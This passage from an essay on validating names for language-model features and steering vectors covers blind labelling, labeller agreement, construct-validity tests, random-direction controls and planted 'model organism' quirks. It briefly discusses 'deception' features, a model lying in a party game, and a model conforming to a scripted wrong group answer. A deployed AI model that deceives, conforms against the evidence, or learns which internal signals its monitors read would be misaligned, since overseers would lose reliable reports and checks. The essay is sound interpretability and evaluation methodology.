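16 / 0.42² ≈ 91

readers for each label, or about 270 in total. Interpretability researchers are scarce, but each could judge several features under different kinds of label, which would reduce the number needed.

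Half of the readers could also be shown a note saying that nobody has tested whether the feature affects what the model writes. If labels mislead mainly by implying a cause, this note should reduce the difference between their effects. The parasite study's companion experiment on accidental symptoms suggests the note may not be enough.

Studies of how names affect judgement should also include language models, because they are often used as judges. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment in which scripted participants all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the model answers. When the prompt did not mention the experiment, none of the three models followed the group. When the prompt named it, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, followed the group in 83.3 percent of trials, while the two Llama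 models hardly changed. The name may have worked as an instruction to behave like Asch's participants, which would be a different effect from bias in reading a label. Still, anyone who gives a model a label and evidence to judge should check whether changing the label changes the verdict.

### Naming without knowing the hypothesis

The simplest precaution is to give the naming, or at least the checking, to people who don't know what the researchers hope to find. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers thought their own judgement might be biased, so they recruited 16 outsiders to judge whether image features were interpretable. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which three people read labels without knowing which program had written them. For each feature, they saw two texts with similar meanings and said which one activated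 it. With the best program's labels, they averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50, when guessing would average 25.

These checks stop researchers from favouring their own method, but in both cases the outsiders judged something the researchers or a program had already produced. Blind naming is stricter because the labeller does not see the existing label, and it can give a different result. For instance, when Claude blindly labelled Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature, it wrote about introspection.

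Researchers name a steering vector before they compute it, so they cannot name it blind, but an outsider can still look at the examples. A researcher could remove the headings "honest" and "dishonest" from the two sets of examples and ask a colleague how the sets differ. If the colleague says that one set is more formal, the researcher has found the problem before computing the vector. This check is not routine, even though it takes perhaps an hour.

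The main drawback of using outsiders is that they may know too little. Someone who doesn't program might label Claude 3 Sonnet's "code error" feature "computer code". Blind naming also does not remove everyday associations, since anyone who reads twenty spy stories may think of the word "deception", whatever their hypothesis.

### Three labellers and a human reviewer

Another precaution is to have several labellers work independently. DECODE, the system that Kim and colleagues tested with the three experts, does this for all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each label every feature. DECODE then scores each label on three metrics, giving nine scores per feature. One metric is the detection score, another tests whether a judge can tell which words within a passage activate the feature, and the third compares the meanings of the label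 and the passages.

DECODE also measures how far the labels agree. It splits them into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each model's phrases share a total weight of 1. If n of the three models contribute to a group, the group's score is

(n − 1)/2 × total weight of its phrases

and the feature's score is the sum over all groups, divided by 3. Suppose Llama writes "missing items", Gemini writes "things left out", and GPT writes "absence" and "legal citations". The first three phrases form one group with a score of 1 × (1 + 1 + ½), or 2.5. "Legal citations" comes from one model only and scores zero. The feature's agreement score is therefore 2.5/3, or about 0.83.

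A person then reviews some of the features in three stages. First, the reviewer compares similar features in pairs to find arbitrary splits. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. A label like "references to 'state'" was accurate, but the boundary between the two features was arbitrary. Second, the reviewer checks whether the labels fit the passages. If they don't, the third stage is to decide whether the labellers missed a pattern or the feature has none. A classifier trained on the reviewer's decisions sorts the remaining features.

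| Verdict | What failed | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern | Feature | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Arbitrary split | Feature | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Missed spelling or grammar | Label | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed topic or tone | Label | 731 | 243 | 590 |

These failures need different remedies. A better labeller can find a missed pattern, but a feature with no pattern needs a new SAE or no label. The experts agree that failures of the feature are far more common, but each made fewer than 170 decisions by hand, which the classifier extended to thousands of features. The "no coherent pattern" row may also include features like the "John" neuron, which looks incoherent until someone examines its effect on the output. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such features may need their own category.

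To measure accuracy, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 classified the 233 features that at least one expert had fully classified by hand. Kim and colleagues used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. Rules based only on the automatic scores scored 0.36, and they classed 58 percent of the features with no coherent pattern as well explained. Individual experts, with their classifiers, scored 0.37 to 0.41, and the three experts together scored 0.62.

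Most of this improvement came from replacing the classifiers' guesses with decisions that another expert had made by hand, which added a net 158 correct answers across the three sessions. Majority voting added a net of only 9. The comparison covered only features that some expert had inspected, so three experts would probably do much worse on all 16,384 features. The researcher also read Claude's reasons before settling each reference answer, which may have anchored those answers, as reading labels first anchored one of the experts.

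### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a labeller chooses the right label for a feature 70 percent of the time and one tempting wrong label 20 percent of the time. If three labellers make their mistakes independently, the chances that all three choose the right label or the wrong one are

0.7³ = 0.343 and 0.2³ = 0.008

so a unanimous choice between the two is right by odds of about 43 to 1. If the labellers always make the same mistakes together, the odds are 0.7 to 0.2, or 3.5 to 1, and the second and third labellers have added nothing.

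Language models probably fall somewhere in between. They learn from much the same text, and five of them agreed on the doubtful decision to count a question about friends towards Stimulation. Labellers can also agree because they see the same evidence. If they see only passages about coffee, they will all choose "coffee", even if the feature is also active on coffins. Kim and colleagues recognise that agreement may reflect a shared bias, so DECODE also uses the metrics, but Llama writes some of the labels and judges two of the three metrics.

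Agreement between labellers is stronger evidence when they have seen different data. One could read the strongest activations, another the weakest, and a third the tokens that the feature promotes. If all three choose "coffee", their agreement can't be due to a gap in one set of passages. Disagreement is informative even between similar models. If two of them read the same passages and write incompatible labels, the passages probably don't contain enough evidence to choose between the labels, and a researcher who keeps only the better-sounding one loses that information.

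### Spotting the intruder

People asked to rate a label can usually find a way to make it fit. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) avoided this by leaving the label out. It studied topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. A researcher typically reads the most probable words in a group and gives it a name such as "painting".

The test mixes a topic's five most probable words with an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. People pick the word that doesn't belong. Among "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If a topic has no clear theme, people can only guess. The score is the share of people who find the intruder.

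Chang and colleagues studied a topic from *New York Times* articles that contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven out of eight people picked "taxis" as the word that didn't belong, although the model had included it in the topic. Someone naming this topic would very likely have called it "politics" and ignored the word "taxis". The study also found that the type of topic model that usually predicted new documents best had the topics that people found least coherent, so a dimension may not deserve a name even if the model fits the data well.

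Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to SAEs. They tried to pick out the one passage in five that didn't activate a given feature. Over 56 features of a small model, they were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven, and any label for a feature in that last group would be of little use to a reader.

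In another version, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. When the weakest passage was placed among four of the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51 percent of the time. So for many features, the strongly and weakly activating passages differ in content, and one short label may not cover both.

Paulo and Belrose also found that the four larger language models' scores correlated more strongly with one another (0.85 to 0.91) than with the human scores (0.77 to 0.84). This fits the suspicion that models share biases. But the person saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature, while the models saw 100. This made the human scores noisier, which would lower their correlations with the models' scores even if the models shared no biases.

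Armstrong and Soelberg's random factors would probably have failed an intruder test, because nobody could say why "warm" and "ambitious" belonged together and "kind" did not. The test takes little effort and exposes names given to things that have no theme. But it can't show which of two names better fits a real theme, and its results depend on the instructions. Chang and colleagues told people to judge by meaning, not spelling, which would make a feature for words beginning with "sta" look worthless.

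### Labels that state their limits

Researchers can state a label's limits in the label itself. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose tools, describes its feature labels as "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names. That is a fair description of labels written from the strongest activations, but a general disclaimer doesn't show where a particular label is wrong. A more useful label would be "stories about deceit; rarely active on the model's own false statements; effect on output untested", because a reader who wanted a lie detector could see that this feature was unsuitable.

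Such labels take longer to write, because somebody has to look for the exceptions, and they are easy to shorten. The Russian students forgot "Depathapy" within a week and remembered a disease, and readers may likewise forget the qualifications and remember deceit. It is safer to put the limit in the words people will repeat. "Deceit-in-stories feature" is clumsy, but people who quote it are more likely to keep the limit than if it were in a footnote to "deception feature".

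### Letters, numerals and invented words

Psychologists have also tried avoiding ordinary words. Charles Spearman called the common factor in mental tests *g*, and complained in 1927 that "intelligence" had acquired so many meanings that it no longer had any. But *g* stood for "general", his 1904 paper had "General Intelligence" in its title, and he speculated that *g* was a kind of mental energy. Many psychologists now use *g* and "general intelligence" interchangeably.

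Researchers still use Roman numerals for the Big Five, but only as a supplement to names. The numerals depend on the order in which factors appear, so "Factor V" would mean Integrity in Hungarian data. Most researchers write the names or abbreviate them to initials such as O and C.

Raymond Cattell went furthest, giving his factors letters and invented names such as "parmia", "threctia" and "premsia". Few readers adopted them, and later editions of his questionnaire, the 16PF, use everyday words like "Social Boldness" and "Sensitivity". One of his names, "surgency", survived as another word for Extraversion. The invented names could also carry assumptions, since "parmia" stood for "parasympathetic immunity", a guess about the nervous system. If a meaningless word like "Depathapy" can make people infer a cause, a technical-sounding invented name may be worse than a plain one.

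A bare number like McDermott's G0034 has fewer associations than a descriptive name. But a number is no help in a search, and an SAE feature's number applies to only one dictionary, so two laboratories can't use it to tell whether they have found the same feature. The historical record suggests that people would soon give the important features nicknames that nobody had checked.

Codes work better as a temporary measure. A researcher comparing a "deception" feature with twenty random ones could have a colleague replace the labels with letters until someone has scored every steered answer. The scorer then can't favour the "deception" feature because of its name, and the published paper can still use descriptive labels.

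## Tests that can show a label to be wrong

Hiding a feature's label until raters have scored the steered answers keeps it from influencing the scores, but doesn't show whether the label is right. To test the label, a researcher has to work out what else should be true if it is right, and then check. Psychologists developed ways of doing this in the 1950s, and some interpretability researchers have recently begun to use them.

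### Anxiety or ambition

Suppose students' scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Someone can use X to predict sweating without naming what it measures, but a psychologist who says that it measures "anxiety proneness" has to address rival explanations. For example, X might measure "academic aspiration", because ambitious students would also be upset by the news.

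*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses an invented example to show how further evidence can decide between two labels, "anxiety" and "aspiration", for what a test X measures. If X measured aspiration, a threat to the students' finances should affect high scorers differently from a failed exam, and X should be related to their career plans. In the example, X barely correlates with vocational aims or social class. It correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, so "anxiety" is the better label.

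Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relationships around a construct its nomological network. These relationships connect the construct to observable things and to other constructs. A label without any expected relationships can't be shown to be wrong, but it also doesn't help predict anything.

A failed prediction doesn't automatically refute a label. The test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to keep the label and revise the theory only if they then test the revised theory on new data. By that rule, Anthropic's explanation of why amplifying an "unsafe and risky code" feature made Claude more cautious needs testing on incidents other than the ones that suggested it.

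### Several traits and several methods

Agreement between two measures is weaker evidence if both also agree with measures of something else. In an early example, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. Edward Thorndike thought this was far too high to reflect the teachers' actual qualities. The raters had probably let a general impression of each teacher affect both scores.

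Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every score as a combination of a trait and a method. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulates all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should clearly agree. They should agree more than measures that share neither trait nor method and, ideally, more than measures of different traits by the same method. The relationships between traits should also be similar across methods.

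In a hypothetical matrix for a language model, a researcher has a steering vector and an SAE feature for each of two labels, "honesty" and "formality". The researcher runs 500 replies through the model and records how strongly each reply registers on all four measures.

| | Honesty, vector | Formality, vector | Honesty, feature | Formality, feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, vector | – | | | |
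| Formality, vector | 0.60 | – | | |
| Honesty, feature | 0.35 | 0.52 | – | |
| Formality, feature | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.60 | – |

The two honesty readings correlate at 0.35, so two quite different methods have found some common signal. But honesty and formality correlate more strongly, at 0.60 when measured by the same method and at 0.52 when measured by different ones. The honesty vector therefore predicts the formality feature better than it predicts the honesty feature.

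Formality could account for nearly all of the agreement. If one factor is all that a set of readings share, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Each 0.52 is then an honesty reading's loading times a formality reading's loading, and 0.80 is the product of the two formality loadings. Dividing cancels the formality loadings and leaves the correlation to expect between the honesty readings:

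0.52 × 0.52 / 0.80 ≈ 0.34

The two readings correlate at 0.35, so the name "honesty" is not justified. A correlation of 0.75 would have supported it much better.

The honesty and formality readings might correlate because honest replies really are more formal. Psychologists often can't rule out this kind of explanation, because they can't create people who are honest but informal. A researcher working with text can easily do so by writing equal numbers of formal truths, casual truths, formal lies and casual lies. Any remaining correlation between the readings then comes from the readings themselves. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for images, using pairs that differ in exactly one attribute to test whether the matching SAE feature responds to the change, and does so selectively.

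Independent methods are harder to find. A vector and an SAE feature from the same layer of the same model may share the same quirks, so counting the model's actual false statements would be a better second method.

Campbell and Fiske found that real matrices usually gave poor results. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with honesty as measured by a word-association test. The association test was unreliable, but two measures with those reliabilities would still have correlated at about 0.55 if both had measured only honesty, apart from random error.

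Recent multitrait-multimethod matrices have given varying results. *EviDial* (2026) used five protocols to assess nine symptoms of depression. Scores for the same symptom correlated at 0.738 on average across protocols, while scores for different symptoms correlated at 0.309 within a protocol. Campbell and Fiske looked for this pattern, but according to the paper it does not establish validity by itself.

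*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) used two programs to score online posts for psychological traits, and their scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.06. The paper attributes this to differences in calibration, but a program can give higher or more widely spread scores than another and still correlate perfectly with it, so calibration in this sense can't be the reason. The paper also reports an average correlation of 0.71 between the two programs' profiles of each post. But the profiles will match if both programs give nearly every post a high score for one trait and a low score for another, even if neither program's scores distinguish one post from another.

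*Case Study*, a web page that applies a validity checklist to SAE features, sets out a matrix with two SAE training runs, probes and an analysis of the model's weights. It can fill in only the comparison between the two training runs, which leaves most of the matrix empty.

### A valence direction in a maze

Valence is how good or bad a state is for whoever is in it. A direction that measured valence in a language model would matter a great deal to anyone concerned about the model's welfare. Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov proposed that training models on mazes gives them a "functional welfare axis". *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the construct validity of a closely related direction, and is the fullest test of this kind so far.

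The model has fifteen moves in an 11-by-11 maze described in text. One kind of tile adds 15 points and another subtracts 15. At a set point, an unavoidable wind carries the model onto one of these tiles. In half the runs, a message three steps earlier warns the model which kind of tile it will be. Each of these runs is paired with one that has the same maze and wind but no warning. After the wind, the model receives its change in score, either as a number ("+15") or in a sentence. The model then has the same information about the outcome in both runs, but it was warned in advance in only one of them.

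Li and colleagues computed the direction as a difference of means between good and bad outcomes. If it measures the valence of the outcome, neither the wording of the score report nor the earlier warning should matter. They tested this by computing the direction in one condition and using it in another. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good outcome gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the signal kept is

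(AUROC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUROC in the original condition − 0.5)

For Qwen3-4B, the AUROC was 0.670 with numbers and 0.648 with sentences, using the same direction. The direction therefore kept 87 percent (0.148/0.170) of its margin above the chance level of 0.5. The last column of the table uses Li and colleagues' figures for a comparison they do not make.

| Model | Number to sentence | Warned to unwarned | Warned direction compared with one computed from unwarned runs |
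|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.61 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The first column is evidence of convergent validity, because at least 0.87 of the signal survives a change of wording. The signal carried over less well from sentences to numbers, where 0.37 to 0.88 of it remained. The second column is evidence against discriminant validity. Only 0.24 to 0.55 of the signal remains when the outcome is the same but the model had no warning.

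The second column probably overstates the failure, because outcomes are harder to read in unwarned runs with any direction. The last column accounts for this by comparing the warned direction with one computed from the unwarned runs. By that standard, three of the models lose about half the signal and Gemma loses none, though Gemma's signal was so weak that its figures mean little. A direction that measured only the outcome should not lose half its signal.

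In another test, Li and colleagues swapped the good warning for the bad one in the transcripts of warned runs and changed nothing else. This slightly reversed the gap between good and bad outcomes. Swapping the sentence about where the model had landed reduced the gap by only 18 percent. The reversal is limited evidence against the valence label, because a direction that measured what the model believed about the outcome would also have reversed. These transcripts had no score report, so the warning was the only explicit statement of whether the tile was good.

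Li and colleagues also tested relationships that a theory of valence would predict. The gap between good and bad should grow as the wind approaches, and it did in three models but shrank in Gemma. The direction should also help predict how many points the model has yet to gain or lose, but it contributed less than 4 percent of the explained variance in every model, below the 10 percent minimum the researchers had set before the main experiment.

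The remaining evidence was causal. Li and colleagues pushed Qwen3-4B along the direction by as much as a bad warning normally would, and 3.8 percent of its moves changed. Eight random directions of the same size each changed at most 1 percent. This would count as success by the usual standard in steering studies, but a real bad warning changed about 41 percent of moves. When they removed the direction, the share of moves on which the twins with good and bad warnings differed fell only from 0.313 to 0.303. So the direction can influence the model's moves, but the model's response to a warning hardly depends on it, at least at the one point where they removed it.

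They then trained Qwen3-4B on mazes by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well, and repeated the tests.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Signal kept, number to sentence | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Signal kept, warned to unwarned | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Contribution to predicting future points | 3.3% | 37.6% |
| Effect of a warning lost when the direction is removed at three layers | 1.8% | 19.3% |
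| Moves changed by adding the direction | 3.8% | 1.0% |

The direction was now much more closely related to future points, and the model relied on it more. Steering the model by adding the direction changed fewer moves than before, partly because the trained model's choices were more fixed. A researcher who had only tried steering might have concluded that the direction had become less important. These results come from a single training run, and a second run with different settings changed the model much less.

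The evidence supports little more than "good-or-bad outcome direction" as a label before training, but "value-related direction" is reasonable afterward. The results count against "valence" if the word means how good the outcome is, regardless of how the model learned of it. They are compatible with theories in which valence depends partly on expectation, as it plausibly does in people, who may enjoy a surprise prize more than one they expected. Two runs with the same outcome can give different readings, so anyone who wants to use the direction to monitor a model's welfare would first have to choose between these meanings.

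### Predicting something new

A label derived from one set of data should predict results in another. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who finds that scores on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate, and who decides that intelligence is "manipulation of words". People who do badly on the tests also express themselves poorly and misread complicated instructions, as the label predicts. But a puzzle with coloured blocks, explained entirely in mime, is also closely related to the same factor. This counts against the verbal label, which had passed the earlier tests because they all involved words.

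The result of checking an SAE feature's label on new texts also depends on which texts and which score the researcher chooses. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active on pets.

| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Fitting pictures that are active | Overlap |
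|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". The overlap score divides the number of pictures that both activate the dimension and fit the label by the number that do either, and only "pet" gets full marks. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by removing half of a correct label's examples or adding as many wrong ones, then checking whether the score fell. Only five scores passed both tests. Correlation passed on an ordinary sample of inputs but failed on a mixture of the most strongly activating inputs and random ones. Researchers often use that mixture because it takes few resources, but it biases scores towards labels that are too broad.

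Predicting behaviour is a harder test, and the "risk-taking" vectors made from descriptions of people failed it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' questionnaire scores on named factors with ratings of 2,500 of their responses to other prompts, and found a gap between the two. It used human ratings of a sample of 300 responses as the main standard, because a language model judge may share the biases of the models it judges.

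A prediction based on a label can succeed even if the label is wrong. For example, a "deception" feature may predict which emails are fraudulent because it responds to requests for money. Cronbach and Meehl therefore give more weight to successful predictions about very different things than to many about similar things.

### Adding and removing a direction

Adding a direction shows whether a model can respond to it, while removing one shows whether the model was relying on it. Li and colleagues' untrained model responded to an added direction but did not rely on it much. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a direction that passed both tests. Adding it made a model's responses derail in the way the researchers were studying. Removing it cut the number that derailed from 21 of 50 to 9, and in a repeat with the other half of the test items, from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction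 changed the wording of most responses but did not stop them derailing.

Those researchers removed the direction at all 80 of the model's layers, because later layers can rebuild what was removed at an earlier one. Li and colleagues removed theirs at only one or three layers, and only at the token where the model chose its move. They acknowledge that the model could have recovered the information from earlier tokens. So if a removal changes nothing, the model may not need the direction, or it may have another copy of the information.

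*Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses a positive control to make null results easier to interpret. The researchers tested whether a model uses a direction that encodes how far the robot has been turned. They added and removed that direction, and as a control they steered along another direction, which encodes where the robot's target is. If steering along the target direction changes the robot's movement, then edits at that point in the model can affect behavior, and a lack of effect from the first direction is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use it.

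Adding a direction can mislead in the opposite way. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that an intervention can activate a pathway that is dormant in the undisturbed model. Even when steering reveals a real influence, *Position* (2026) points out that this shows a feature to be causally relevant, not indivisible. An "honesty vector" that also contains formality will pass both tests if the honesty part produces the effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends also using control behaviours to test whether a component is specific to a behaviour. For example, removing an honesty direction should change how often the model lies without changing how often it uses contractions.

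### Random directions as controls

A large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, show how easily this change can be mistaken for success. They trained three models on invented medical notes that each ended with a patient's name, ID number, phone number and email address. They then looked for SAE features that would suppress each kind of detail, following a method other researchers had used to protect privacy.

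Lee and colleagues tried 36 combinations of model, layer and type of detail. 17 looked successful when judged by whether the correct details became less probable. They then pushed the models equally hard in random directions at the same tokens. To pass, the chosen feature had to have at least five times the effect of the random directions and push the correct details down the ranking of possible next words. Only 1 of the 36 passed. The fivefold requirement is strict, but lowering it to twofold raised the total only to 3.

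In one layer of Gemma, the selection procedure picked the same feature for all four types of detail, and random directions suppressed all four better than that feature did. Four separate labels, such as "patient names" and "phone numbers", would have described this one feature.

The choice of random directions also matters. A model's activity has thousands of dimensions, and it seldom varies much along a direction picked entirely at random. In one layer of Llama, the feature chosen for names had a much larger effect than such directions. But when Lee and colleagues compared it with 20 other features from the same SAE, 14 had a larger effect. The Llama study of consciousness claims used neither kind of control.

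Some directions damage a model's output more than others, so matching the size of the push is not enough. The steering grid included checks for broken text for this reason. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) goes further and compares directions at the same level of side effects. Suppose a push of 10 units along a "deception" feature garbles 30 percent of a model's answers, while a random push of 10 units garbles 5 percent. The researcher would increase the random push until it also garbled 30 percent, then compare how often the model told the truth under each push. If the two pushes now had the same effect on truthfulness, the "deception" feature would differ from the random direction only in doing more damage per unit of push.

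A set of features can have a larger effect than a random set and still be given the wrong name. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for features that would help a model decide when to admit that it doesn't know something. Deleting 200 SAE features changed how often the model declined to answer by 4 to 8 standard deviations more than deleting 200 random ones. Calling them "calibration features" would have been wrong, because deleting them made the model invent more. When Vicentino checked the answers about things the model should have known, the share of wrong ones had risen from 62 to 77 percent, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8 percent to zero.

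### Planting the answer

Most of these tests are run without knowing what a feature really represents. Researchers can avoid this problem by making artificial data from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes such a dataset, made from 3,200 features. Several kinds of SAE explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance in this data but recovered almost none of the features. Someone who labelled the entries in those SAEs' dictionaries would have been naming features that were not in the data, and could have taken the good reconstruction score as reassurance.

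Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made larger and more realistic artificial data, in which some features are related or belong to broader ones. They call this a lower-bound test. An SAE that fails on data built from sparse features is unlikely to work on a language model, where the data may not have that structure, but passing doesn't show that it will work on a real model.

Another approach is to train a real model to have a known quirk, then see whether a method can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how far such results can be trusted. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed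 it about equally often.

Szablewski and colleagues tested tools including the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Its descriptions led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1 percent of the time when a model had been trained on the quirk directly, and 16.3 percent of the time when a model had learned it by imitating one of those directly trained models. The quirks looked the same in the models' behavior, so the difference came from how the models had acquired them. The researchers suggest that the usual training data leave an obvious trace because their style is so unnatural. SAEs gave too little signal to be included in the main results.

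Planting a deception feature to validate a label is a better way to show that a method fails than to show that it works. A method may find lying that researchers recently trained into a model and still miss lying that arose by accident during months of ordinary training.

### Writing down the rivals first

Researchers can make almost any result fit a label afterwards. *Case Study* observes that the usual evidence for an SAE label is circular, because researchers check the label against the same strong examples that suggested it. It also lists other things a "deception" feature might track, such as formal language with negation or long sentences.

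Three texts would be enough to separate these labels. A short, casual lie should activate a deception feature but neither of the others. A lease clause saying what a tenant may not do should activate the other two but not a deception feature. A long, rambling, truthful story about a holiday should activate only a feature for long sentences. Writing these predictions down before the test prevents a researcher from later defending the deception label by calling the lease clause slightly deceptive.

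Thinking of good rival labels takes some imagination, and people who already believe a label may not try very hard. Blind labelling can supply some rivals that they would miss, but no list is complete. Campbell and Fiske make the same point about their matrix, which can show that a trait differs from the others in it but never that it differs from every possible trait.

### Testing "deception" without a theory of it

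These methods were designed for traits that psychologists had theories about, but researchers have no agreed theory of deception in a language model. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Similarly, suppressing a "deception" feature did not stop Llama from lying in a party game, and a researcher will see this as evidence against the label only if they count bluffing as deception.

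But a theory does not have to come first. People accepted thermometers because the readings more or less agreed with their own rough sense of hot and cold. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists eventually explained why they worked. People now trust the thermometer even when a room feels warmer than the reading. Campbell and Fiske also meant their requirements to suit fields with little theory.

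A researcher needs at least one firm view about what the construct is not. Most people would agree, for example, that an honest mistake is not deception. If a feature is just as active when a model is honestly mistaken as when it lies, "deception" is a bad label under any reasonable definition. With no more theory than this, tests can rule out the worst labels but can't do much to establish a good one.

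### Tools that work under any name

Some researchers don't need the label to be right. *Beyond the Black Box* identifies each feature by its model, SAE and index number, and adds labels only to help readers follow its results. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour can't reveal what a steering vector represents, but they describe this limitation as "representational, not functional". For example, a vector that reliably makes a chatbot more polite is useful even if "politeness" is the wrong word for it.

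This is a good reason to skip some of the tests, such as the matrix and the list of rivals, but not the others. Vicentino's features would have been a bad tool under any name, and only counting correct answers could show this. The one feature that passed Lee and colleagues' tests changed the model's scores on three standard exams by at most a point, whereas two that failed lowered them by 12 to 34 points. Someone who cares only about results still has to check for side effects, and should compare the tool with a random push, which takes less work to find.

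The name matters again when someone uses the tool for a new purpose. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a counsellor who has to predict how a client will behave in an unusual situation and can rely on test X only if it measures anxiety.

Each check leaves some errors undetected, so the choice between them depends on which mistake would do the most harm.

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
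|---|---|---|
| Several traits read by several methods | The reading mostly reflects a related trait or the method | The related trait is not in the matrix, or the methods share a bias |
| Scoring a label on an ordinary sample of new texts | The label is too broad or too narrow | The feature's effect differs from what activates it |
| Predicting behaviour | The label fits what a model says but not what it does | The prediction succeeds for another reason |
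| Adding a direction | The direction has no influence on the model | The model doesn't normally use the direction |
| Removing a direction | The model doesn't rely on the direction | The model has a spare copy |
| Random directions of the same size | Any push would have the same effect | The chosen direction does more general damage |
| Random directions that do the same damage | The effect comes from general damage | The effect is specific but has the wrong name |
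| Planted features or quirks | The method fails even when the answer is known | The method works only on planted answers |
| Rival labels written down in advance | Another label predicts the results better | Nobody thought of the right label |
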